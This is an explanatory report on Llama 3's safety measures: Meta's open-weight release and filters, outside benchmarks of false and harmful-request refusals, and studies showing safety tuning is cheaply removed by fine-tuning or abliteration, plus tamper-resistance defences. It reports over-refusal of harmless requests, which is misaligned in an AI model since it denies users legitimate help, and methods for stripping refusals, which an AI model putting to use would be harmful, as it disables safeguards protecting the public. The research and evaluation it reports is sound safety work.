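# Llama 3's Safety Measures: How Outsiders Judged Them and How Easily the Safety Tuning Is Removed

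## What Meta released and whom it made responsible for safety

Llama 3 is a family of large language models, AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Meta released it on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, 8B and 70B, named for their 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes. Each size came as a base model, which had only been through the initial training on text, and as an Instruct model, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline harmful requests.

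Meta published the weights of all four. Anyone who accepted the licence could download them, run them on their own hardware and change them. Meta also released a model card (the developer's document on a model's training, test results, intended uses and risks), an updated guide for developers and some optional safety software. *Introducing Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024) presented all this as a "system-level approach", in which the model was one part of a larger system and the people who built the other parts would look after much of its safety. How well this works depends on whether anyone builds those other parts and who does so.

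### Open weights and hosted access

Most people use language models that run on a company's servers, and they receive only the model's answers. The company can therefore filter requests and answers, look for patterns of misuse, close accounts and replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Users got the old model back without having to do anything or even hear of the problem. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

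Hosting sites can still take a model down after its weights are public. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think this is a real obstacle for many casual misusers, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already saved. In the model card, Meta describes Llama 3 as a "static model" and promises safer versions of the tuned models later, but these will help only people who switch to them.

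Many users want this lack of central control. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, researchers can test it without asking permission, and speakers of a small language can adapt it. None of them has to pay for the first stage of training, which took Meta 7.7 million hours of processor time. Bengio and colleagues judge that such benefits may outweigh the added risk of releasing models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

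"Open weights" describes Llama 3 more exactly than "open source", the term Meta uses. Meta described the training text only as "a new mix of publicly available online data", and the licence sets conditions, including that a company with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for separate permission.

### How Meta trained the Instruct models to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a body of text, which for Llama 3 was over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it hasn't yet learned to act as an assistant. It may answer a question, or it may follow it with more questions, as an exam paper would.

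Meta then began safety tuning by showing the model risky prompts with the safe, helpful answers it wanted, and adjusting the weights to make such answers more likely. *Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3* (Meta, 2024) explains that people next compared the model's responses and marked which was better and safer. Developers commonly use such ratings to train a second model that predicts raters' scores, then adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. Meta's launch post lists one method of this sort, proximal policy optimization, along with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers directly, without a second model. Testers inside and outside the company tried to provoke bad answers (red teaming), and Meta tuned and tested again. It also trained the model on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill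 a computer program, because developers had complained that Llama 2 refused too many of them.

All of this tuning changes only the model's weights. The Instruct model has no separate list of banned topics; its tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else it learned. Such tuning also does not reliably remove what the model learned in pretraining. Meta says it filtered out low-quality, duplicate and explicit material from the pretraining text, along with sources full of private personal information, but it mentions no filter for material on weapons or hacking. It also warns developers against filtering too heavily for safety, because a model that has not been trained on unsafe content may later fail to recognise it. So the Instruct model probably contains much the same dangerous information as the base model, but gives it out less readily.

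The base models had none of this tuning. In its *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), the April 2024 edition of which covers Llama 3 by name, Meta writes that it applied safety mitigations to "the fine-tuned versions", and it recommends that anyone who uses a base model tune it themselves. Meta published the base models because some developers have uses that "would benefit from custom policies". This is sensible, since a company that wants its own rules may well prefer to start from a model trained without Meta's. But it also means that a person who wants a Llama 3 with no training to refuse can download one without having to remove any safety tuning. The base models are not obscure, either. Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, has shown about 1.5 million downloads of the 8B base model in a single month, though one machine can download the same files many times, and most of the people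 downloading them presumably have ordinary products or research in mind.

### Where Meta drew the line

Meta was open about leaving much of the responsibility for safety to developers. It writes in the model card that foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build products on, are "not designed to meet every developer preference on safety levels". In the guide, it makes developers "responsible for assessing risks" associated with their use case and for applying good practice to deal with them.

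Meta's division of responsibility rests on a distinction between model-level and system-level safety. Model-level safety comes from training data and tuning, so its effects are contained in the weights that developers download. System-level safety comes from what developers add around the model, such as filters on user inputs and model outputs. Meta did model-level work on the Instruct versions. It asks developers to decide what content their product should allow, tune the model further if needed, filter content, test, and give users a way to report problems. Meta's launch post recommends checking all inputs and outputs.

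Making the model as strict as possible would also make it less useful, as Meta illustrates with an example. If a product has a policy against helping with scams and a user asks how a Ponzi scheme operates, the model can refuse, which is safe but unhelpful, or explain in full, which is useful but might help a swindler. Any rule that blocks more harmful requests will also block more legitimate ones, such as a question about how to protect oneself from identity theft. A bank training its fraud staff and a company making a homework helper for children would reasonably choose different levels of strictness, and Meta cannot know which of them is using the weights. Meta also concedes that safeguards trained into a model "will not have perfect performance and may be subverted", which is a good reason to use filters as well.

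This argument is fair, but it is weaker for requests that no product should answer, such as how to make a nerve agent, because developers' preferences vary little there. Meta did assess a few such dangers before release, including chemical and biological weapons. The larger problem is that the argument relies on a developer with customers and a reputation to stand between the model and the user. When someone runs Llama 3 alone at home, developer and user are the same person. The licence makes that person "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using" the model, so the person who would have to install the safeguards is the one they are meant to stop. If that person alters the model and passes it on, it is unclear who should be held responsible for any harm, as Bengio and colleagues note of open-weight models in general.

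### The safeguards Meta supplied

Llama Guard 2, the main piece of system-level software in the release, is a separate 8B model built on Llama 3 that only classifies text. A developer can run it on the user's message before the message reaches the main model, and on the main model's answer before the user sees it. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 2* documentation, it outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the violated categories if the text is unsafe. There are eleven categories by default, from violent crimes to privacy, and developers can rewrite them.

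In the model card for Llama Guard 2, Meta (2024) reports that on an internal test of model responses the tool failed to flag about 4% of the unsafe ones concerning violent crimes, 26% of those concerning chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and 28% of those concerning self-harm. It wrongly flagged 4% of safe content overall. These figures depend on a cut-off that developers can adjust to catch more unsafe responses, at the expense of more false alarms. The filter is still worth having behind a model that refuses most harmful requests by itself, since a harmful request has to get past both. But multiplying the two failure rates could understate how often both fail, because a request worded obliquely enough to get past the tuning may well get past the filter too, particularly when the filter is closely related to the model it guards.

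Code Shield scans code that a model has written for mistakes that would leave a program open to attack, such as a form through which an outsider could slip commands into a database. Meta's *CodeShield* page describes a quick first scan and a slower one for anything suspicious, which together cover more than 50 known types of weakness. According to the *CodeShield* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, developers can have it block insecure code or just attach a warning. It is meant to protect people who use AI-written code in good faith, not to screen requests for harmful intent.

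Both tools are optional. The weights don't depend on them, so a private user can run the model without installing either. Casper and colleagues write that external filters can be very valuable to release with an open-weight model, but that anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off.

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to anyone who accesses or uses the model. Prohibited uses include terrorism, child exploitation, malware, weapons development, military purposes, fraud, disinformation, and passing off the model's output as written by a human. The licence incorporates the policy, so breaching the policy also breaches the licence. Meta may then end the licence, which requires the user to stop using the model and delete it.

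Of the three, only the policy binds a private user, and it is a legal restriction that cannot stop the model from running. Meta can act on a breach only if it finds out about it. It provides an email address for reports, but people misusing a model on their own computer are unlikely to report themselves, and nobody else may know. Meta asks for contact details on the official download page, but the licence lets people pass on copies if they include its terms, and Meta has no contact details for the recipients.

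A case involving an earlier Llama model gives some idea of how enforcement works. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that researchers, some of them at the Chinese military's leading research academy, had used a Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta said the use was unauthorized and violated its policy. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and a Meta vice president doubted that its small set of military training data had achieved much, so the case is weak evidence of harm. It is better evidence about detection, because the reporters learned of ChatBIT from a paper by its makers, and users with something to hide would not write one.

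### One request by two routes

In one of Meta's examples, someone asks how to steal money from their boss. If they ask Meta AI, the assistant that Meta built on Llama 3 and put into its apps, a classifier should detect the request when it arrives. The model, which Meta tuned further for this product, should reply that it can't give guidance on breaking the law. If it starts to help anyway, a filter on responses may catch the answer before the user sees it. All of this happens on Meta's servers, so if someone reports an answer that got through, Meta can change the filters or the model for everyone.

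If the same person downloads the 8B Instruct model and types the same words on a laptop, no classifier checks the message or the answer unless they have installed one. The model will most likely decline, because the safety tuning came with the weights. If it complies, Meta doesn't learn of it. The person can reword the question as often as they like without risking an account ban. They can also alter the weights, and experiments since the release have shown that the tuning is easy to remove. The base model has no safety tuning, so its only safeguard is the policy the person accepted when downloading it.

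## Outside tests of its refusals and reviews of its risk disclosures

Safety tuning can fail by letting a model answer requests it should decline, or by making it decline harmless requests that look harmful, which is called a false refusal. Developers complained about false refusals in Llama 2.

### The complaint about Llama 2 and the first reactions to Llama 3

The technology news site The Information tried out Llama 2 early in 2024. According to The Star's *Meta plans launch of new AI language model Llama 3 in July* (2024), the model refused to explain how to prank a friend, win a war or kill a car engine, and Meta's researchers were trying to "loosen up" its successor. In *Behind Meta’s Effort to Make Llama 3 More Engaging*, Huang describes asking Meta AI, which then ran on Llama 2, how to kill a car engine and getting a short lecture on harmful and illegal activities.

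Refusals like these can drive users away. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Refusals on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers, though voters were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive.

Meta said in its launch material that Llama 3 was "significantly less likely" than Llama 2 to refuse wrongly. The model card repeats the claim and mentions internal tests, but gives no figure from them. Ollama, which makes software for running models on one's own computer, published a figure the day after the release. Its post, *Llama 3 is not very censored* (2024), says Llama 3 made less than a third as many false refusals as Llama 2. The post lists two papers as sources but doesn't tie the figure to either. It also shows the small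 versions of both models answering the same questions. Asked to help kill time at an airport, Llama 2 declined to assist with "illegal or unethical activities", while Llama 3 suggested exploring the terminal.

Programmers discussing the post on Hacker News mostly agreed that the model had improved. One, andy99, thought it was "definitely still censored" but better at avoiding false refusals. Another, cchance, could not get it to write ordinary web-scraping code. A third sent the 8B model the same vulgar but harmless request for statistics four times. It refused three times and answered once, so single examples are not reliable evidence.

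Llama 3 70B was also popular on Chatbot Arena, but we can infer little about its refusals from that. *What's up with Llama 3?*, a May 2024 analysis by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, found that the model did best on open-ended writing and gave friendlier answers than its rivals. LMSYS did not measure how often the model refused.

### What OR-Bench found

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on harmless prompts that sound risky. They wanted a harder test than XSTest, a set of 250 hand-written questions, because Llama 3 70B could already answer nearly all of those properly. They had a model with few safety restrictions write harmful requests and then rewrite each one as five harmless prompts that still sounded risky. For example, a question about breaking into a house became one from somebody who had lost their keys. Three models then voted on whether each rewritten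 prompt was harmless, and the 80,000 prompts that a majority judged harmless made up the set.

The researchers drew about 1,000 hard prompts from this set, each of which at least three large models had refused. They also kept about 600 harmful requests so that a model couldn't look good by answering everything. The table gives the results for the Llama models, including Llama 3.1, the updated family Meta released in July 2024. A dash means the paper reports no result.

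| Model | Refused, of 80,000 harmless prompts | Refused, of the hard harmless prompts | Answered, of the harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.5% | 87.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.9% | 96.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% | 69.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.2% | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 31.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | 6.0% | 21.0% |

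These results support Meta's claim. They also suggest that Ollama's figure was about right for the large model but overstated the improvement in the small one. On the full set, Llama 3 70B made about a sixth as many false refusals as Llama 2 70B, while Llama 3 8B made about two fifths as many as Llama 2 7B. Meta gives a likely reason in its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024). Its small models needed a larger share of safety examples in training and were worse at telling harmful requests from ones that only resembled them.

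Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts by whether a group of models, including Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, had refused them. This raised those two models' refusal rates on the hard set. Llama 3.1 had no part in the selection, so some of the apparent fall from 37.7% for Llama 3 70B to 3.0% for Llama 3.1 70B probably comes from this selection method. The researchers say that the hard set amplifies refusals and that the full set is closer to normal use.

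Choosing prompts that several models refuse also tends to pick out harmful prompts that were mislabelled as harmless. For example, one of the paper's sample "harmless" prompts asks for misleading information about marginalised communities "that I should be aware of", and refusing it isn't clearly an error.

A second problem is that the test may favour Llama 3 70B, which was one of the three judges that voted on which prompts were harmless. If the model tends to refuse prompts it considers harmful, its vote would have removed some of the prompts it would have refused. Cui and colleagues argue that judging and refusing are distinct abilities and that the bias is small. Their data give them some support, since Gemini 1.5 Pro was also a judge and still refused 88.0% of the hard prompts. But Llama 3 70B may still have a small advantage. This problem doesn't affect the 8B model's improvement over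 Llama 2, because the 8B model had no vote.

### Whether the model became less safe

Llama 3 70B did worse than Llama 2 70B on harmful requests, as the last column of the table shows. It answered about one in five, while Llama 2 70B answered almost none. Across all the models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Cui and colleagues conclude that most models reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other.

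The 21.3% includes sexual requests, more than half of which Llama 3 70B answered. A sample request in this category asks about discreet ways to have public sex, which many people would consider less serious than a request about weapons. Without that category, the average was still about 17%, against 0.3% for Llama 2 70B. Llama 3 70B was strictest about illegal acts and self-harm, where it answered about 4% of requests. On AdvBench, an older and narrower set of harmful requests, it answered only 3.3%. All these figures are compliance rates, which count the requests a model tries to answer, so a useless answer counts as much as a dangerous one.

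The trade-off between avoiding false refusals and refusing harmful requests varies between models in these data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly more of the hard harmless prompts than Llama 3 70B (43.8%) and answered 3.0% of the harmful requests. GPT-4 Turbo did better than Llama 3 70B on both measures, with 12.7% and 3.5%, although it was also one of the judges. Llama 3.1 405B made far fewer false refusals than Llama 3 70B while answering about the same share of harmful requests. So Meta could probably have reduced false refusals in April 2024 without making Llama 3 answer as many harmful requests as it did.

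Whoever runs the model can also change how often it refuses, without any training, by changing its instructions. When Cui and colleagues added a standing instruction to be helpful and safe, Llama 3 70B refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones. A Hacker News user reported that more permissive instructions got the 8B model to write security-testing scripts it had first refused.

### Why later studies disagree

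In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues had 16 models label texts while playing a person with a given race, religion, gender or disability. On the most sensitive task, rating how offensive a text is, the refusal rate was 87.36% for Llama 2 13B, 23.45% for Llama 3 8B, 6.12% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.10% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from later in 2024. Llama 3 8B almost never refused on a logic task with no sensitive content.

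Role-playing caused many of Llama 3 8B's refusals. Its refusal rate on offensive texts was about 14 percentage points lower without an assigned persona. Refusals also varied by persona. Averaged over the two sensitive tasks, the Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 models refused almost half the time when they had to answer as a Black person.

Llama 3.1 405B refused only 6.0% of OR-Bench's hard set, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *FalseReject* that it fully answered just 56.28% of about 1,100 harmless prompts.

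Differences in the prompts explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues had one model write requests that seemed increasingly dangerous while another tried to determine whether they really were dangerous. They kept a prompt only if at least one of a pool of models refused it, and human annotators then selected the ones a model could answer safely given enough context. Many of these prompts are deliberately ambiguous, whereas labelling a text for offensiveness is a routine task that involves unpleasant material.

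The two studies also scored answers differently. Zhang and colleagues did not count a cautious partial answer as a full one. If partial answers count, Llama 3.1 405B was helpful on 74.56% of the prompts and refused about a quarter outright. The two studies are compatible if later versions rarely refuse a prompt just because it contains a sensitive word but still have trouble when the user's purpose is unclear. Neither study reports how often the models refuse in everyday use.

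Meta has since published its own refusal rate. According to EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*, Meta says Llama 4 refuses less than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7%. This figure covers a narrower set of questions than the claim made for Llama 3.

### What the model card discloses about dangerous uses

Refusal tests count how often a model tries to help, but they don't measure whether its help would make anybody more dangerous. In April 2024, outsiders relied largely on Meta's model card to answer that question. The card, which NousResearch hosts in full, has a passage on each of three "critical risks".

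The first covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and powerful explosives. Meta tested the model's responses repeatedly during training. It also brought in outside experts for an uplift test, which measures whether a model helps people with a dangerous task more than existing tools do, in this case web search. That is the right thing to test in a model anyone can download, but Meta does not give the result, the number of participants or the size of the model they used.

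Meta used its own test suite, CyberSecEval, to measure how often Llama 3 suggested insecure code and how often it agreed to help with a cyber attack. Meta reports that the model was "in the same range or safer than models of equivalent coding capability". It gives no scores and doesn't name the other models, so a reader can't tell how safe that range is. The suite is public, though, so others could run the tests themselves.

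The passage on child safety describes how experts probed the model in several ways and how Meta used the results to widen its tests, but it does not report those results.

The same card gives scores to a decimal place on more than a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, alongside Llama 2's results. There are good reasons to keep the details of weapons tests private, since a list of the questions a model answered well could help someone misuse it, but those reasons don't apply to a one-line conclusion. Meta (2023) came close to giving such a conclusion for Llama 2 in its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, where it called its findings on weapons "marginal" and said it had mitigated them, although it gave no figures there either.

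The model card's omission of an uplift result is easier to understand given Meta's layered view of safety. Read literally, the card treats safety as a property of a particular deployment. But when a user installs no safeguards, what matters is how much the model could help if it did not refuse, which the missing result would have shown.

### What the July 2024 paper added

Three months later, Meta supplied much of the missing information in the paper that accompanied Llama 3.1. The paper calls the new models "Llama 3", and many of its safety results are for the 405B version, which Meta had not finished in April. So it answers the criticism of the model card only indirectly.

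For its weapons study, Meta gave teams of two, some with formal scientific training and some without, six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack. One group could use only the internet, while the other also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail, ability to avoid detection and likelihood of success. Teams with either the 70B or the 405B model did not do significantly better than those with only the internet, and Meta judged that releasing the models carried a low risk of adding to the threat.

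This is reassuring about the April models too, since they were generally less capable than the 405B. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not report the number of teams or their scores, so readers can't judge how large an effect the study might have missed. Meta also doesn't state whether the models in the study would refuse dangerous questions. If they did, safety tuning that a user can remove could partly explain the lack of uplift.

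Meta described its cyber study more fully. It recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of whom had experience attacking computer systems. Each volunteer tried one simulated attack using only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the 405B model as well. Neither the experts nor the novices improved significantly. Because everyone had the model on the second attempt, practice should have made it look more helpful than it was. This makes the negative result more convincing. Meta also had the models attack a vulnerable machine on their own, and the 70B model failed to break in on all 20 attempts and the 405B model on all 23.

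Other cyber results were less reassuring. The 405B model complied with 10.4% of requests to run malicious code, against 3.8% for the 70B. Instructions hidden in text that the 405B model was processing hijacked it 21.7% of the time. Meta advised developers to add a filter, Llama Guard 3, the successor to the one released in April. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that this filter roughly halved the two models' compliance with requests for help with cyber attacks when it checked both requests and answers. It also raised false refusals to 10%, or to 2% if it checked only the answers.

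Meta also compared the general safety of the 405B model and competing models, using more than 4,000 prompts for each language or ability. Without a filter, the 405B model broke Meta's safety rules much less often than a rival open model but made more false refusals. Meta did not name the rivals and conceded that outsiders could not reproduce the numbers because the tests were internal. On child safety, the July paper repeats the card's passage almost word for word, and neither reports any findings.

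### How an independent scorecard rated Meta's disclosures

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their main models, with one point available for each item. The December 2025 edition assessed Llama 4 rather than Llama 3, but its items cover much the same information that readers of the Llama 3 model card had wanted.

In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta scored zero on all eight items about risk evaluation and the safety measures applied in training. To earn the point for risk evaluation, a company must publish precise measurements for most of the risks it lists, such as how often attempts to get help with each kind of harm succeed. Meta described a process for assessing the risk that remained after its safety measures but did not disclose the results. It also scored zero on the items about how much safety training changed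 the model's behaviour and which outside organisations tested the model before release.

A zero here means only that Meta did not disclose something; it may still have done it. A company can even earn the index's point for outside testing by disclosing that it had none. Stanford CRFM did credit Meta with publishing the thresholds at which it would consider a risk too high. The April 2024 card would probably have failed the item on risk evaluation for the same reason Llama 4 did. The July paper might have come closer to passing because it gave rates for several cyber risks.

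## Experiments on removing the safety tuning and on making it last

The refusal tests used Llama 3 as Meta released it. Before that release, researchers had already shown that someone with the weights could easily remove Llama 2's refusals.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 3

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safety tuning from Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one graphics processor (GPU) and less than $200. They did this by fine-tuning the models, which means continuing their training on new examples. The original 70B model refused 744 of the 783 harmful requests the researchers had assembled, and the modified one refused five. The modified model also refused only five of the 520 requests in AdvBench, or about 1%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, went from 62% to 63%,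 so it had not become noticeably less capable.

The researchers kept the modified weights and their training data private. They thought models of the time had limited potential for misuse but expected later ones to be more dangerous. They urged developers to test what fine-tuning could do before releasing any weights.

Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, repeated the removal of safety tuning on Llama 3 for Palisade Research, an AI safety group. On a single GPU, it took one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B. Even the slower, more established method in the study cost less than $2.50 for the 70B model. The change also fits in a small file that other people can add to their own copies of the model, so only one person has to remove the tuning.

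Volkov also tested abliteration, which edits a model's weights without retraining so that the model largely stops refusing requests. Scores on standard multiple-choice tests fell very little with any of the methods, although the abliterated model Volkov measured was a copy made by other researchers.

Volkov measured harmfulness by the compliance rate on HarmBench, a public set of 510 harmful prompts on subjects from chemical weapons to misinformation. A classifier labels each answer by whether the model did what the prompt asked. The modified models complied about as often as models did under the best prompt-based methods in HarmBench's own comparison. The headline result excludes some prompts, including those asking for copyrighted text, on which every known method does poorly.

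Volkov points out that a model with a high compliance rate "may output gibberish". Volkov thought the harmful answers looked reasonably good and promised a new version of the paper by 12 August 2024 that would properly compare their quality with the original model's. The site that hosts the paper lists only the original version of 1 July. The multiple-choice scores don't show how good the harmful answers were, since a model can pick the right option in an exam and still write poor instructions. *Badllama 3* is therefore good evidence that the refusals went away, but much weaker evidence about how useful the answers were.

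### Why removal is cheap

Safety tuning is easy to remove because it leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over largely unchanged abilities. Someone who wants Llama 3 to stop refusing only has to disrupt the safety tuning and doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry or biology.

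*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group FAR.AI, tested Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to what a weapons-maker or hacker would need. The model scored 73% on the biology questions before abliteration and 74% after. Its compliance with requests about biological weapons rose from almost zero to 98%.

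Fine-tuning can also remove the safety tuning by accident. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on safe answers only, its compliance with those requests still rose to 86%. A company that adapts Llama 3 for an ordinary purpose may therefore weaken its refusals, and would be wise to test them again afterwards.

The same study provides some of the evidence missing from Volkov's. A grader typically rated fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original model's, while abliterated models did about as well as the original. But a trivia answer may be only a few words long, so these ratings are weak evidence of how well the models would write a long set of technical instructions.

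### Does removal matter if the base model is public?

The base models never had any safety tuning, so a sceptic could reasonably ask what a misuser gains by removing it from the Instruct model. Volkov similarly observes that most open-weight models have no safety tuning and are free to download.

The objection is right about knowledge but less convincing about usefulness. Getting reliable answers from a base model takes some skill, whereas a modified copy of the Instruct model loses the refusals but keeps most of its training as an assistant. A capable team could tune the base model itself, so a modified copy would save it only some time. Someone with little expertise might find the base model frustrating but could get a working assistant by using a copy that someone else has modified.

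The size of this difference is unclear. Volkov compared the modified copies with the Instruct models, not the base models, and FAR.AI built its toolkit for chat models. Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) write in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, their plain-language summary, that base models might require adaptations. In any case, the objection doesn't make the safety tuning look any better, because if the base model serves a misuser just as well, the tuning was never much of an obstacle to that person.

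### The safety gap

To capture both a model's knowledge and its tendency to share it in one score, FAR.AI's researchers multiply its accuracy on WMDP by its compliance rate on a separate set of dangerous requests. The safety gap is the difference between this score before and after someone removes the safeguards.

A hypothetical model that gets 70% of the WMDP questions right and complies with 10% of dangerous requests would score 0.70 × 0.10, or 0.07. If removing the safety tuning raised compliance to 95% and left accuracy unchanged, the score would rise to 0.67. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.60.

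The table applies this to biology for the Llama models that FAR.AI tested. The scores come from multiplying the study's rounded figures. None of the models is from the April 2024 release, but they are closely related to the ones that are. The researchers could not abliterate the 405B model with their equipment.

| Model | Accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Score as released | Score after fine-tuning | Score after abliteration |
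|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 39% | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.68 | – |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. This holds between the smallest and largest models, but not at every step. After fine-tuning, the gap is only 0.34 for Llama 3.1 70B, against 0.53 for the 8B model, because the unmodified 70B model already complied with 39% of the requests. A small gap can therefore mean that a model refused less often to begin with. The score after removal is more informative for judging a release, and it rises fairly steadily with size.

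A more basic problem with the score is that weak models can earn points by guessing. WMDP questions have four options, so random guessing gets 25% right, and a model with no relevant knowledge that complied 95% of the time would score 0.24. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, which at 95% compliance would give 0.44. The 1B model's scores are therefore poor evidence that it has any dangerous knowledge. The larger models' accuracy is too high to be explained by choosing the longest answer.

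The researchers also acknowledge that their score combines answers to two different sets of questions. The WMDP questions are harmless in themselves, and nobody checked whether the replies to the dangerous requests were correct. If a model answers the dangerous requests less accurately than the WMDP questions, the score overstates the danger. The score also doesn't measure uplift.

Even so, the 405B row is a good argument for testing models with their safeguards removed. A developer that tested only the released version would see a score of 0.03 and miss the 0.68 that the model scores without safeguards. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell, Meta had not removed the safeguards for its own weapons tests.

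### Training a model to resist removal

Because ordinary safety tuning is so easy to remove, a developer could try to train a model to resist its removal. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried this on Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first suppressed the model's hazardous knowledge, then repeatedly simulated attempts to restore that knowledge and adjusted the weights so that those attempts would fail.

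The undefended model scored 70.5% on WMDP's biology questions. The defended one averaged 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks, not far above guessing, while models with earlier defences recovered to between 61% and 66%. The defence also substantially reduced accuracy on exam subjects unrelated to biology, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

Tamirisa and colleagues' method was much less effective at protecting refusals than at hiding specialised knowledge. After attacks, a version trained to keep refusing still complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Instruct model, and its score for conversation dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

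Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the biology version. They ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random element in the training. The results varied widely, but for each attack the best run brought accuracy back above 60%. Someone attacking a downloaded model can try as often as they like and keep the best result, so the best run matters more than the average.

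The retest also revealed problems that the original paper had missed. The defended model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. It also answered more harmful requests than before. The share it answered rose from 22.2% to 32.2% on one set and from 4.3% to 18.8% on another. Qi and colleagues still thought such defences worth pursuing, but wanted researchers to make more limited claims about them. They compared this to the way a safe may be rated only to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

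*TamperBench* (2026), a public test suite covering 21 open-weight models, notes that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. Outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

A newer defence protects refusals better, at least on a small model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) trains the model against longer simulated attacks. After one attack, a 1.5B Qwen model trained this way complied with 18% of AdvBench requests, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary tuning. After another attack the gap was smaller, at 71% compared with 76%. Tamirisa and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary tuning in these tests.

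These defences also concentrate on fine-tuning, which is only one way to alter a model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, applied abliteration to defended copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On one set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 5% to 26% in the copy defended with Tamirisa and colleagues' method, and from 2% to 73% in a copy defended with a rival method. These figures are somewhat inflated, because a request counted as answered if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it. But it is hard to dispute the researchers' general conclusion that a safeguard remains vulnerable if it leaves harmful knowledge in the model, because somebody may find another way to get it out.

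### Keeping the knowledge out

The alternative is to never teach the model the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats from the training text. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of pretraining, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

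The filtered models continued to do poorly on the hazardous biology questions through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. These attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs. Volkov's attack on Llama 3 8B took one minute, but it only had to stop the model from refusing, while these had to teach the models a subject. The researchers measured no loss in unrelated abilities, so filtering harmed such abilities much less than Tamirisa and colleagues' training did.

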